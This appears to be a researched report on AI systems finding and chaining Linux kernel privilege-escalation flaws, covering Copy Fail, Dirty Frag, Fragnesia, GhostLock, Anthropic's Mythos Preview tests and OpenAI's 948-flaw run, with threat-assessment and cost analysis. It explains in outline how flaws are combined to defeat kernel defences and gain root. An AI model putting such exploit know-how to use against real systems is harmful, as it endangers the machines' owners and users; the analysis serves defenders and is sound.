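# AI-discovered software vulnerabilities, Linux kernel exploits and the assessment of cyber threats

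## What is a kernel flaw worth to an attacker, and what did threat assessments assume?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid. Finding these mistakes and turning them into working attacks has long been slow work for a small number of specialists. AI systems now do part of that work on some of the most widely used software, including Linux, the operating system that runs much of the world's cloud computing. How much more dangerous this makes real attackers depends on what a flaw was worth to them before and on what the people who assess cyber threats assumed.

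### Flaws, exploits and scores

Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel that became public in April 2026. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, devices and permissions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Theori found the flaw, which dates from 2017, with an AI tool that analyses source code. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use it to become root, the Linux account with full control of the machine. This is called local privilege escalation. Kernels are a good place to look for such flaws because a program that exploits a kernel flaw may gain the kernel's own permissions. These are frequently the highest on the machine, according to MITRE's *TID-219*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats.

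An exploit is a program or procedure that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. Not every coding mistake leads to one. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites estimates of 3 to 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. Some of these mistakes don't affect security, and some that do are useless to an attacker because they give no route to anything valuable. A proof of concept shows that an attack can work on one version of a system, but it needs more work to become an exploit that works on every version an attacker might meet.

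A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone finds or uses it. An n-day is public and has a fix, but many machines still lack it. Copy Fail went from zero-day to n-day in about five weeks. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the Linux security team received the report on 23 March, developers committed a fix to the main kernel source on 1 April, and public disclosure came on 29 April. A fix in the main source protects a machine only after its distribution (such as Ubuntu or Red Hat) packages it and an administrator installs the package. Until the distribution releases that package, the machine's owner may face an n-day with nothing to install.

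Most known flaws also get a public identifier called a CVE. According to the Linux kernel documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and often nobody can tell whether it is at the time it is fixed, so the team that assigns CVEs errs heavily on the side of assigning one. The team still assigns them only to flaws that pose a possible security risk, according to the Linux news site LWN, though many readers thought every bug fix got one. A kernel CVE therefore marks a possible security problem and doesn't prove that a working attack exists, so a large number of them is weak evidence of danger, whether people or AI found the flaws. The list may also be incomplete, because the kernel documentation rules out automatic CVEs for flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

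Defenders commonly rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by the non-profit FIRST. Its base score runs from 0 to 10, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*, and Copy Fail's 7.8 counts as high. The base score describes the flaw itself, and FIRST treats exposure and threat as separate from it. Public descriptions can also be wrong about what a flaw can do. Ablon and Bogart, who had access to the records of a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY, found that the group was using one flaw for privilege escalation even though its CVE entry described it as a way to knock a system offline.

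### One intrusion in outline

A company might run its public website on a rented Linux server alongside a dozen other services, each in its own container. A container is a kind of partition that keeps a program and its files separate from the others on the machine.

An intruder who gets in with a password stolen from an employee, or through a flaw in the web application, can run commands only as an ordinary account or as the restricted account under which the website runs. This foothold may give access to the website's own files, but permissions probably block access to the payroll database in the next container, other people's accounts and the security logs. *T1068 Exploitation for Privilege Escalation*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives this limited access as the usual reason intruders need a privilege escalation.

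A working kernel exploit gives an intruder root access, and with it the ability to read everything on the machine, interfere with its monitoring and arrange a way back in. Containers offer limited protection because they share the host machine's kernel, so one vulnerable kernel exposes every container that runs on it (MITRE's *TID-207* covers escapes of this kind). According to MITRE's *Escape to Host*, an attacker who reaches the host can then get into the other containers and move to other machines on the network. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail vulnerability enables Linux root privilege escalation* (2026) advised customers to treat any case of an outsider running code in a container as a potential compromise of the whole host.

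Without a way in, such as a stolen password or a flawed web application, an intruder gains nothing from a kernel exploit, because there is no account to escalate from. Microsoft described Copy Fail as not remotely exploitable in isolation, but highly damaging once an attacker has some other way in. Such flaws are called "local", a word that is easy to misread. Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly told its readers that the attacker must have physical access to the machine. An ordinary account is enough, and its holder can log in remotely.

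The worth of a local flaw therefore depends on what else the attacker has. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, notes that attackers cannot reach some vulnerabilities until they have exploited others, so it recommends that analysts look at sets of flaws together. A similar idea underlies the "kill chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to theft or sabotage. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016) explains that a defender can stop the intrusion by breaking any one stage, because the attacker has to succeed at all of them, though it adds that real intrusions may not always be so linear. The boundary between an ordinary account and root is one place where a defender can hope to break the chain, but a good kernel exploit lets the attacker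 cross it.

Even an attacker with a foothold often needs more than one flaw, because kernel developers build in mitigations, defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an ordinary local user can already read and write anywhere in the kernel's memory. Defences that hold up in that case should also cover the many flaws that give an attacker less. A single flaw may therefore supply only one part of an exploit chain, a sequence of vulnerabilities in which none is enough alone. BUSBY's researchers once found what looked like a very serious flaw, one that would run any program in a certain location. They had no way to put a program there, so the flaw was useless to them without others to supply that step.

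Chains are also fragile. If three flaws each work 90% of the time, independently, the chain works about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one of them works only half the time, that drops to about 40%. Failures matter more in the kernel than elsewhere because a failed attempt can crash the whole machine and prompt an administrator to investigate. Copy Fail needed no chain, and Microsoft found that it worked reliably and across distributions, which partly explains the alarm.

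A flaw's value to an attacker also depends on how long it stays secret. In the RAND data, which cover more than 200 zero-day exploits of many kinds from 2002 to 2016, the average exploit lasted 6.9 years after its discovery before the flaw became public, though a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. For a given stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. An attacker with a good exploit could therefore expect to keep it for some time. But the data come from a period when human researchers, with different methods and tastes, seldom found the same flaw. That expectation may no longer hold if many people run similar AI tools over the same code.

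### From a flaw to a threat

The Bank of England uses "threat" to mean whoever takes advantage of a vulnerability, not the vulnerability itself. Analysts therefore spend much of their time on the attacker, usually by asking about intent, opportunity and capability. Michael Cloppert of Lockheed Martin set out this scheme in an article for SANS, a security training company. Intent is what the adversary is after, opportunity depends on timing and knowledge of the target, and capability covers the skill, money, people and technology the adversary can use. Robert M. Lee says in *Cyber Intelligence Part 5* that a threat exists only where all three combine. A 2026 SANS course brochure still defines cyber threat intelligence as the analysis of an adversary's intent, opportunity and capability to do harm. NIST uses "targeting" instead of "opportunity", but its approach is much the same.

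In the example of the company with the rented server, a criminal gang has the intent, because it wants to lock the company's files and demand a ransom. The stolen password gives it the opportunity. If nobody in the gang can write or buy a kernel exploit, the gang is limited to an ordinary account, and the analyst rates the risk lower. Cloppert gives a similar example, in which the target may be vulnerable and the adversary keen, but the adversary poses less risk if it cannot write or obtain the exploit.

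A risk estimate depends a good deal on the estimate of attackers' capability. Cloppert treats risk as the product of vulnerability, impact and threat. NIST prescribes no formula, but asks assessors to estimate how likely an attack is to begin and how likely it is then to do harm, and to combine the two. If the factors are multiplied, an assessor who thinks one hostile group in a hundred can exploit a flaw, when ten in a hundred can, understates the risk tenfold even if everything else is right. NIST also warns of "threat shifting", in which adversaries change their targets or methods to get around defences and tend to take the easiest route. If kernel exploits become easy to obtain, adversaries may well use them in attacks that previously did without them.

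### Four older assumptions

Assessors could seldom measure capability directly, so they relied on rules of thumb. Four of these are relevant to kernel flaws. They were working habits more than written doctrine, and each had some merit.

Working kernel exploits are scarce because experts are scarce. Ablon and Bogart put the number of top-tier researchers, people who can write reliable exploits, at between 300 and 3,000. The experts they asked disagreed: one guessed 1,500 worldwide, while another thought 3,000 worked for US defence contractors alone. Many more people find flaws without building full attacks. One platform that pays for reports of flaws had more than 26,000 researchers, although just ten of them had collected 23% of the money. The same study found that any serious attacker could likely get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, and that most of an exploit's price came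 from its inherent value and short supply, with labour a smaller part. Scarcity probably did little to stop governments or well-funded criminals, but it kept out the much larger number of less serious attackers.

Most attackers lack the resources to chain flaws. Each flaw takes time to find and test, and all of them have to work together on the same version of the same system. BUSBY's records give some support to this. When the group found an exploitable flaw but never built the exploit, the reason was a missing capability or condition about half the time. These flaws could still become useful later. Many exploit developers keep track of such flaws and check them again when new code comes out, because this takes less effort than hunting for new ones. Rechecking takes patience and skilled work, so an attacker with cheap automated labour could do much more of it.

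A local flaw is generally less urgent than a remote one because an attacker must first gain access to the machine, and the scoring system rates it lower for that reason. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* defines a network attack as one whose possible attackers may include the entire internet. The version 3.1 formula adds a term for impact to a term for ease of exploitation and rounds up. Copy Fail's impact term is about 5.9 and its exploitation term about 1.8, which gives a score of 7.8. If an attacker could use the same flaw over the network from an ordinary account, the exploitation term would rise to 2.8 and the score to 8.8. If no account were needed, the score would be 9.8. A two-point difference is enough to move a flaw well down a busy administrator's list. Rating local flaws lower makes sense where access is hard to get, but there is little reason to do so on a university server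 with thousands of student accounts, or a cloud machine that runs strangers' code in containers, because attackers can easily get access to those.

One assumption was that defenders have weeks to act once a patch is published. The closest support in the RAND study is a median of 22 days to develop a fully functional exploit after a researcher had found an exploitable flaw. But that figure is for private developers who were working on flaws they had found themselves, without a published patch to guide them, and who had to meet a high standard of reliability. Even so, almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, and only one in ten took more than 90 days. For Copy Fail, a working exploit was public within 24 hours of disclosure, according to UCLA. Two days after disclosure, Microsoft reported that the flaw was already in the KEV catalog, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that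 attackers have exploited, although most of the activity Microsoft could see was testing. By then the fix had been in the public kernel source for four weeks, available to anyone who recognised what it repaired.

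## Which Linux kernel flaws have AI systems found and combined?

The public record of AI finding flaws in the Linux kernel starts in 2025, and the achievements vary greatly in difficulty. Finding one flaw is easier than combining several into a working attack, and working from the source code alone is harder than working with a good hint from an expert. News reports often obscure both differences. At least one well-known flaw has a reputation as an AI discovery, although the person who found it never described it as one.

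### The first finds

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan was checking a part of the kernel that shares files over a network when OpenAI released its o3 model. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan first tested the model on a flaw Heelan had already found by hand. Heelan selected about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told o3 what type of flaw to look for and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and produced 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs.

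Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But another of its reports described a similar flaw that was new to Heelan. This was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it, and it occurred only when two connections to the same server overlapped in a certain way. o3 had no tools and couldn't run the code, so it must have found the flaw by reading alone. In some of its reports, o3 also recognised that Heelan's proposed fix for the known flaw was incomplete.

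Heelan assisted the AI system by choosing the target, the code and the type of flaw, and then had to pick out the correct report from a set in which false reports outnumbered true ones by about 50 to 1. Heelan reports a single flaw, and doesn't say how old it was or describe a working exploit for it.

By early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, was finding kernel flaws with much less direction. Lynch (2026), in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, reports on a conference talk in which Carlini described pointing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at the kernel's source code and asking where the vulnerabilities were. The underlying model was Claude Opus 4.6. One of the flaws was again in code that shares files over a network, where the server could write a reply of 1,056 bytes into a space meant for 112. It was about 23 years old. (Lynch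 dates it to March 2003, but the change record in the article carries a September date.)

Most of the human work came afterwards. Lynch counted five kernel flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported, but Carlini hadn't had time to check several hundred other crashes. He didn't want to send reports that might be worthless to the kernel's maintainers, the developers responsible for its various parts. There may be fewer vulnerabilities than crashes, since one mistake can cause many crashes and some crashes are of no use to an attacker. Carlini said that he had never found a flaw of this kind himself before using the model.

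He also repeated the search with older models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then eight and six months old, found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found.

### Claude Mythos Preview and chains of flaws

Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts its success rate at developing exploits without help close to zero. The report, which Anthropic published on 7 April 2026, describes a newer model that could both find and exploit flaws.

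People chose the software and set up an isolated copy for the model to work on. They gave the model a short request to find a vulnerability, and in almost every case nobody intervened after that. The team tested exploits on systems with all the usual defences switched on. Outside contractors checked flaws before the company reported them to maintainers.

Over several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found a number of flaws that let an attacker write outside the memory set aside for a task, and an attacker could trigger many of them from another machine. The model failed to turn any of these into a working exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. This failure matters for interpreting an earlier talk in which Carlini described some of the flaws found by Opus 4.6 as remotely exploitable, because attackers need more than a flaw they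 can reach over the network to take over a machine. Mythos Preview did achieve a remote takeover of FreeBSD, a different operating system, where the defences that would normally have stopped it did not cover the flawed code.

The model did much better when it started from an ordinary account on a Linux machine. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two, three or sometimes four kernel flaws and gained root access.

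The model needed more than one flaw because a kernel flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading or changing a piece of kernel memory. Linux also places the kernel at a random location in memory, so an attacker who can only write doesn't know where to write. A second flaw that allows reading can reveal the location. In one reported case, the model used one flaw to get past this defence, another to read an important data structure and a third to make the change that led to root access.

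The exploit developers in the RAND study often had to set a flaw aside until they found the missing piece. Mythos Preview found the missing pieces itself, at least in these cases, which weakens the assumption that only attackers with a lot of patient expert labour can build chains. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that the model's ability to build complete attacks had concerned them more than its ability to find complex flaws.

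Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April. Most of the flaws were unfixed or only recently fixed, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that lets anyone confirm, once the file is released, that Anthropic had that exact file in April. It doesn't show that the file contains a working exploit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty. The evidence for the chains was therefore mostly Anthropic's own claims about its model, though it had committed to releasing documents that could prove those claims wrong.

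The n-day test is easier to judge because the flaws were already public. The team gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory-corruption flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to select those that looked exploitable. It selected 40, and the team then asked it to write a privilege escalation exploit for each, using other flaws as well if one wasn't enough. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

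That means the model produced at least 21 working exploits from the original 100 flaws. Its success rate of more than half applies only to the flaws it considered promising, not to all kernel flaws. But an attacker would also choose the promising ones, and one working exploit would probably be enough to get root on a machine that is a year behind on updates.

Some of the model's success may come from memory, since in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs for the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the model wrote exploits of similar sophistication for new flaws. Their reply is reasonable, but it relies on exploits that were still secret. The two exploits that the team describes in detail, one of which combined several flaws, needed a network permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users.

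Nobody helped the model between the initial request and the finished exploit. The team spent several days verifying and writing up the two examples, and warned that its explanation might contain mistakes because none of them were kernel developers. The team was more confident that the exploits worked, since running them gave root access.

### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Copy Fail involved a single flaw, and the search for it began with a human idea. According to Theori's own account, *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), the researcher Taeyang Lee had already studied how ordinary programs can reach the kernel's cryptography code. The kernel keeps copies of files in memory to avoid fetching them from disk each time. Lee realised that a program could pass these copies to the cryptography code and suspected that researchers had neglected this as a source of vulnerabilities.

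He then used Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, to search all of that code, giving it his observation as a hint. The scan took about an hour. Copy Fail was the most severe flaw it found, but it also found other serious ones, including a second privilege escalation. Im doesn't report a scan without the hint, so it's hard to tell how much the tool contributed to the discovery. The tool clearly made it possible to search so much code in an hour, but Lee decided where to look. Im also doesn't credit the tool with writing the exploit.

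The flaw was about nine years old and resulted from changes that developers made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each reasonable by itself. After the last change, an ordinary user could become root by altering the in-memory copy of a file that they had permission only to read. Logic flaws like this one are hard for older automated tools to detect. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes, but Carlini and colleagues explain that a program with a logic flaw may never fail so obviously.

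Copy Fail involves two ordinary kernel features but only one vulnerability. Im's summary describes it as "chaining" the two features, which could suggest an exploit chain.

Copy Fail, which AI helped to find, received its CVE identifier only on 22 April 2026, three weeks after the fix entered the main kernel source and a week before public disclosure. According to Borecraft (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 1 May, citing evidence of active exploitation.

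One day after the disclosure, the independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag, which also gives an ordinary user root access by altering files in memory. In the Register article *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) grouped it with Copy Fail and Fragnesia to show how AI tools "can pry open security holes with just a prompt or two".

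The evidence for counting Dirty Frag as an AI discovery is poor. In *Dirty Frag*, Kim names Copy Fail as the motivation for the research and doesn't mention AI. The Record's *Dirty Frag* (2026) discusses how AI speeds up the search for flaws, but it credits Kim with this discovery and doesn't report any use of AI in it. Kim also had the skill to find such a flaw without AI. He lists a 2025 Pwnie Award for best privilege escalation and wins against Red Hat Linux at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2025 and 2026. He may have used AI without saying so, but on the available evidence AI contributed only indirectly, because the AI-assisted discovery of Copy Fail gave Kim an idea of where to look.

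Dirty Frag consists of two flaws, one from January 2017 and one from June 2023. Kim describes them as a chain, and The Record explains that neither is enough on its own for a reliable attack. But they are closer to alternatives than to successive steps in one attack, as the Mythos Preview flaws were, because each covers systems where the other fails. One is present on most distributions but needs a permission that Ubuntu sometimes denies. The other doesn't need that permission, but it affects a component that Ubuntu loads by default and most distributions lack.

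Kim had intended to keep the details secret until patches were ready, but on 7 May an unknown third party published an exploit. Kim released his own the same day, after consulting the maintainers. No distribution had a patch yet. AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches by 8 May.

The 5 May fix for one of the Dirty Frag flaws then accidentally made another flaw, Fragnesia, exploitable. Kim traced Fragnesia to this fix in an analysis that Solar Designer (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Re: Linux kernel LPE* on 13 May, the day the flaw became public. By Kim's account, attackers could have used it for only about nine days. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fragnesia Flaw Hands Linux Local Users Root Access* (2026) reported instead that it affected all kernels released before 13 May. Kim's account is more convincing because it identifies the change responsible. He also found that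 the first patch proposed for Fragnesia missed other routes to the same flaw.

AI helped find the Fragnesia flaw, but the published credit makes this easy to overlook. The disclosure quoted in James's *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026) credits "William Bowling with the V12 team", which sounds like a group of people. V12 is the security firm Zellic's automated bug finder, originally for a language used in blockchain programs, according to Zellic's *Introducing V12*. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* (2026) reports that Bowling, who works at Zellic, had help from the company's AI auditing tool. None of these accounts explains what he asked the tool to do or how he checked its output, so how they divided the work is unknown, and the safest description is an AI-assisted discovery of one flaw. Microsoft had seen no evidence of attacks with Fragnesia by mid-May, according to Help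 Net Security.

### GhostLock and CVE-2026-53264

GhostLock, a single use-after-free flaw that became public by mid-July, had been in the kernel for about 15 years. Whittaker (2026) reports in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* that Nebula Security credits the discovery to VEGA, its AI platform for vulnerability research. The company's researchers demonstrated an exploit that gave an ordinary user root access in about five seconds and worked 97% of the time. They reported that attackers could also use the flaw to escape from containers.

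Whittaker's headline credits AI alone, while the article says AI "helped uncover" the flaw. The article doesn't say who chose the code, whether VEGA received any hints or who wrote the exploit. Nebula Security also has a commercial interest in making VEGA look autonomous. GhostLock is good evidence that AI can help find an old and serious kernel flaw, but it reveals little about how much the AI can do alone.

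The roles of the researcher and the AI are better documented for CVE-2026-53264. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Lee Jia Jie found the flaw during an internship at STAR Labs, a Singapore security firm. He used AI to identify the flaw, produce a crash that proved it was real and make the exploit more reliable. The flaw depends on two operations happening in the wrong order within a very short time. Further optimisation cut the wait for that to happen from more than 15 minutes to about five seconds.

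The flaw had existed for two to three years and could give an ordinary user root. It needed certain kernel settings, and Jia Jie tested the exploit on a CentOS Stream 9 desktop, so it has a narrower reach than Copy Fail. Mascellino describes the project as Jia Jie's first work on the Linux kernel, but Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* (2026) quotes him comparing it with his earlier exploit for a kernel n-day. Both may have been part of the same internship. Jia Jie did the work with AI assistance. He said the AI sped up his search but had blind spots and made reasoning errors, and that detailed knowledge of the code still helped him find what automated systems missed.

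Someone else's AI system, KyleBot, reported the same flaw two days before the hacking contest at which Jia Jie had hoped to present his exploit. Such overlaps were uncommon in the RAND data. One case doesn't establish a new rate, but there are other signs that discoveries now overlap more. Vaughan-Nichols reports that Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told The Register that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates, which Robinson attributed to AI. Kernel exploits may therefore not stay secret for as long as they used to.

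### Were flaws like these always common?

A sceptic could argue that Linux has always had local privilege escalations and that only the publicity is new. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, came close to this view in May when he told The Register that he saw no real increase in bug fixes, that developers fix such bugs every day, and that naming them and publishing exploits had become fashionable. He also considered the recent bugs minor because few systems still have untrusted users.

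In the same article, Igor Seletskiy, the chief executive of CloudLinux, said that one or two kernel privilege escalations a year typically affect many distributions or versions, and that two had now appeared about a week apart. His account and Kroah-Hartman's can both be right, because the two men are probably counting different things. Kroah-Hartman means the steady flow of mistakes that might let someone gain privileges, while Seletskiy means the few that become serious problems across the Linux world.

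Even by Seletskiy's measure, the famous cases of 2026 are weaker evidence than they look. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia came out within two weeks, but they weren't independent, because Copy Fail inspired the search for Dirty Frag and a Dirty Frag fix caused Fragnesia. If these three count as one event, the next is GhostLock, about eleven weeks after Copy Fail. If such events occurred at random at the old rate of one or two a year, the chance of at least one more within eleven weeks of the first would be between about 19% and 34%. That would be a little unlucky, but not surprising enough to require AI as the explanation.

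The stronger evidence is the number of flaws a single AI system can find. Anthropic's testing produced nearly a dozen chains from one model in about a month. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports that one automated run validated 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities in Linux. These results fit Kroah-Hartman's remark that such flaws were always plentiful. The effort needed to find them and prove they were usable used to be rare.

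His point about untrusted users is correct for many machines, such as personal workstations and single-customer servers, where Help Net Security also considers these flaws less of a risk. But an intruder with a stolen password is also an untrusted user, even if every legitimate user is trustworthy.

The cases differ as follows in what the AI did and in whether the attack combined several flaws.

| Case | Age of flaw | AI's part | People's part | Flaws used |
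|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan's find with o3 (2025) | Not stated | Found it by reading selected code | Chose code and flaw type; sifted reports | One; no exploit described |
| Carlini's find with Claude Code (2026) | About 23 years | Found it with little direction | Chose the kernel; checked results | One |
| Mythos Preview, new flaws | Not stated | Found and combined them without help after the first request | Chose the target; set up the test | Two to four, in nearly a dozen cases |
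| Mythos Preview, n-day test | Public since 2024 or 2025 | Selected 40 of 100; exploited more than half | Supplied the list; checked examples | One or more |
| Copy Fail | About 9 years | Found it in a scan of about an hour | Supplied the key idea | One |
| Dirty Frag | About 9 and 3 years | None credited | Kim found both | Two, largely as alternatives |
| Fragnesia | About 9 days | Helped to find it | Bowling worked with the tool; details unknown | One |
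| GhostLock | About 15 years | Credited with finding it | Not described | One |
| CVE-2026-53264 | 2 to 3 years | Identified it; helped with the exploit | Jia Jie directed the work | One |

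## What does a working kernel exploit now cost to produce?

In October 2026 OpenAI ran one automated search of the Linux kernel and obtained working root exploits for 948 distinct flaws. The search cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. This is the best public evidence on cost so far, partly because the total includes failed attempts. But the per-flaw figure is an average over a large batch, and OpenAI used its own models and staff, so an attacker's costs may be quite different.

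### OpenAI's run

The system first searched the source code for possible flaws, then tried to reproduce each one on a test machine, tested whether it could build a working exploit, and drafted a fix. OpenAI identifies the model it used only as "our cyber model". *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the model as unreleased.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux*, by gagarin0 (2026), a contributor to the Russian site Linux.org.ru, gives the most detailed figures. The system selected about 2.8 million lines of code, some 7% of the kernel, and reported 2,308 candidate flaws in them. It reproduced 1,724 (75%) of these and produced exploits for 948 distinct flaws, which is 55% of the reproduced flaws and 41% of the candidates. Another 291 demonstrations leaked information from the kernel without giving root. These leaks have some value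 because they can supply one step of an exploit chain.

Some of the 584 candidates that the system failed to reproduce may still be real flaws that it lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm (Antipov, 2026, *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*). Even if all 584 were false, three real flaws for every false one would be a large change from Heelan's 2025 test, where false reports outnumbered true ones by about 50 to 1.

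Press accounts disagree about how long the run took. *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες* (Amprazis, 2026) gives a headline figure of 30 hours for everything. Antipov reports 12 hours for the search, 30 hours to reproduce the flaws, and ten days for the whole study. The 30 hours therefore seem to cover only the reproduction stage, and ten days is the better figure for the whole effort.

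OpenAI had tried something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That run produced exploits for 166 distinct flaws and cost about $514,000, or roughly $3,100 per flaw. By October the cost per flaw had fallen by almost 60%, and the number of flaws exploited was 5.7 times as high. The newer model probably accounts for much of the difference, but OpenAI may also have improved the rest of the system in those three months, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

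Each successful exploit cost an average of $359, according to gagarin0. The system wrote 1,169 of them, some for the same flaw, so successful exploits account for about $420,000, or 35% of the total cost. The rest presumably went on failed exploit attempts, searching for flaws, reproducing them and drafting fixes. An attacker who already knows about a flaw, for example from a published patch, could skip most of that work.

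### Why contest prizes are a poor comparison

OpenAI compared its costs with past prizes at two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) puts those prizes at $20,000 to $70,000 per exploit, or 16 to 55 times what OpenAI paid. At that rate, prizes for all 948 flaws would total $18.9 million to $66.3 million, although Antipov points out that this total doesn't refer to any real sale or award.

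Nobody would pay $66.3 million for these exploits. A contest has a limited budget and rewards a handful of entries, so its organisers would cut the prize long before the 948th entry. They also pass the flaw to the developers, who repair it, whereas a criminal gang or an intelligence agency pays for an exploit that stays secret and keeps working. Such a buyer might offer more than $70,000 for a single good exploit, but far less for each one if hundreds were on sale.

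Prizes don't measure the cost of labour either, because they have to attract people who may work for weeks and win nothing. This happened to Lee Jia Jie when, two days before the contest, KyleBot reported the flaw he had found.

In the RAND data, the median exploit took 22 days to write once a researcher had found the flaw. If a specialist costs $1,000 a day (an assumption, and probably a low one for people this scarce), the labour costs roughly $22,000. In OpenAI's run, writing an exploit cost $359, about a sixtieth as much. BUSBY held its exploits to a high standard of reliability, so the true gap may be smaller, but even a much smaller gap would matter.

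### What the average leaves out

The $1,280 covers only the use of the model, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. It leaves out the cost of the engineers who built the system and the people who checked its output. OpenNET reports that a person checked every exploit and patch in the final stage, but gagarin0 says that many of the fixes were still under review when OpenAI published. If reviewers were paid $100 an hour, each hour spent per flaw would add about $95,000, or 8% of the bill. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which introduces the wider programme behind the run, describes expert review as part of the method, so this cost is unlikely to disappear soon.

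The figure of $1,280 per flaw also excludes the cost of earlier attempts. If OpenAI needed the July run to make the October run work, adding July's full cost to October's would raise the figure to about $1,820. Development work between the two runs would add more.

The figure of 948 also depends on what counts as one flaw. OpenAI merged 1,169 exploits into 948 flaws, each with its own draft fix. A stricter rule might merge flaws that stem from the same mistake repeated in several places, which would raise the cost per flaw. In one early run, OpenAI found that 20 of 200 successful attacks had gained root through a different flaw from the one the system was supposed to be testing, and it later tightened the procedure. In another case, according to OpenNET, the system attacked a flaw in QEMU, the software that ran the test machines, instead of one in the kernel. Such mix-ups make the count of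 flaws less certain, but they would matter little to an attacker as long as the target had the flaw that gave them root.

That last condition matters because a machine is exposed only to flaws in the parts of the kernel it uses. OpenAI tested the exploits on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with the standard defences switched on. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the root exploits also worked in the setup used for kernelCTF, a Google contest with a hardened system that exposes much less of the kernel to ordinary users. The cost per exploit is much higher if the $1,213,430 is divided by those 21 rather than by all the root exploits.

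| Result of the October run | Number | Total bill divided by this number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working root exploits, including repeats | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws with a working root exploit | 948 | $1,280 |
| Root exploits that worked in Google's hardened setup | 21 | $57,782 |

By the last of these measures, the run wasn't cheap, since the cost falls within the range of contest prizes. But OpenAI wasn't targeting Google's setup. A search limited to the code the setup exposes would have skipped most of the 948 and should have cost much less per success. The 21 exploits are also impressive compared with the contest's record, since all its entrants together had demonstrated only 26 root exploits in 2026 by the time of OpenNET's article. Hardening a system evidently removes most of the flaws an attacker could use, but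 it leaves more than enough for one attack.

Evidence from outside OpenAI gives some support to the general picture, but not to the price. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Microsoft team that used a different AI system on the kernel. The team sent 59 bug reports to the kernel's developers, received 33 CVEs and demonstrated eight root exploits. That is about one exploit for every seven reports, compared with two for every five candidates in OpenAI's run. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's is based on the bugs it chose to report.

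### The price of a first success

An attacker who needs only one exploit can stop as soon as one works, which avoids the total bill of $1.2 million but doesn't reduce the average cost per exploit. If each candidate costs $526 to find and test and has a 41% chance of yielding an exploit, independently of the others, the expected cost of the first success is $526 ÷ 0.41, which is still about $1,280.

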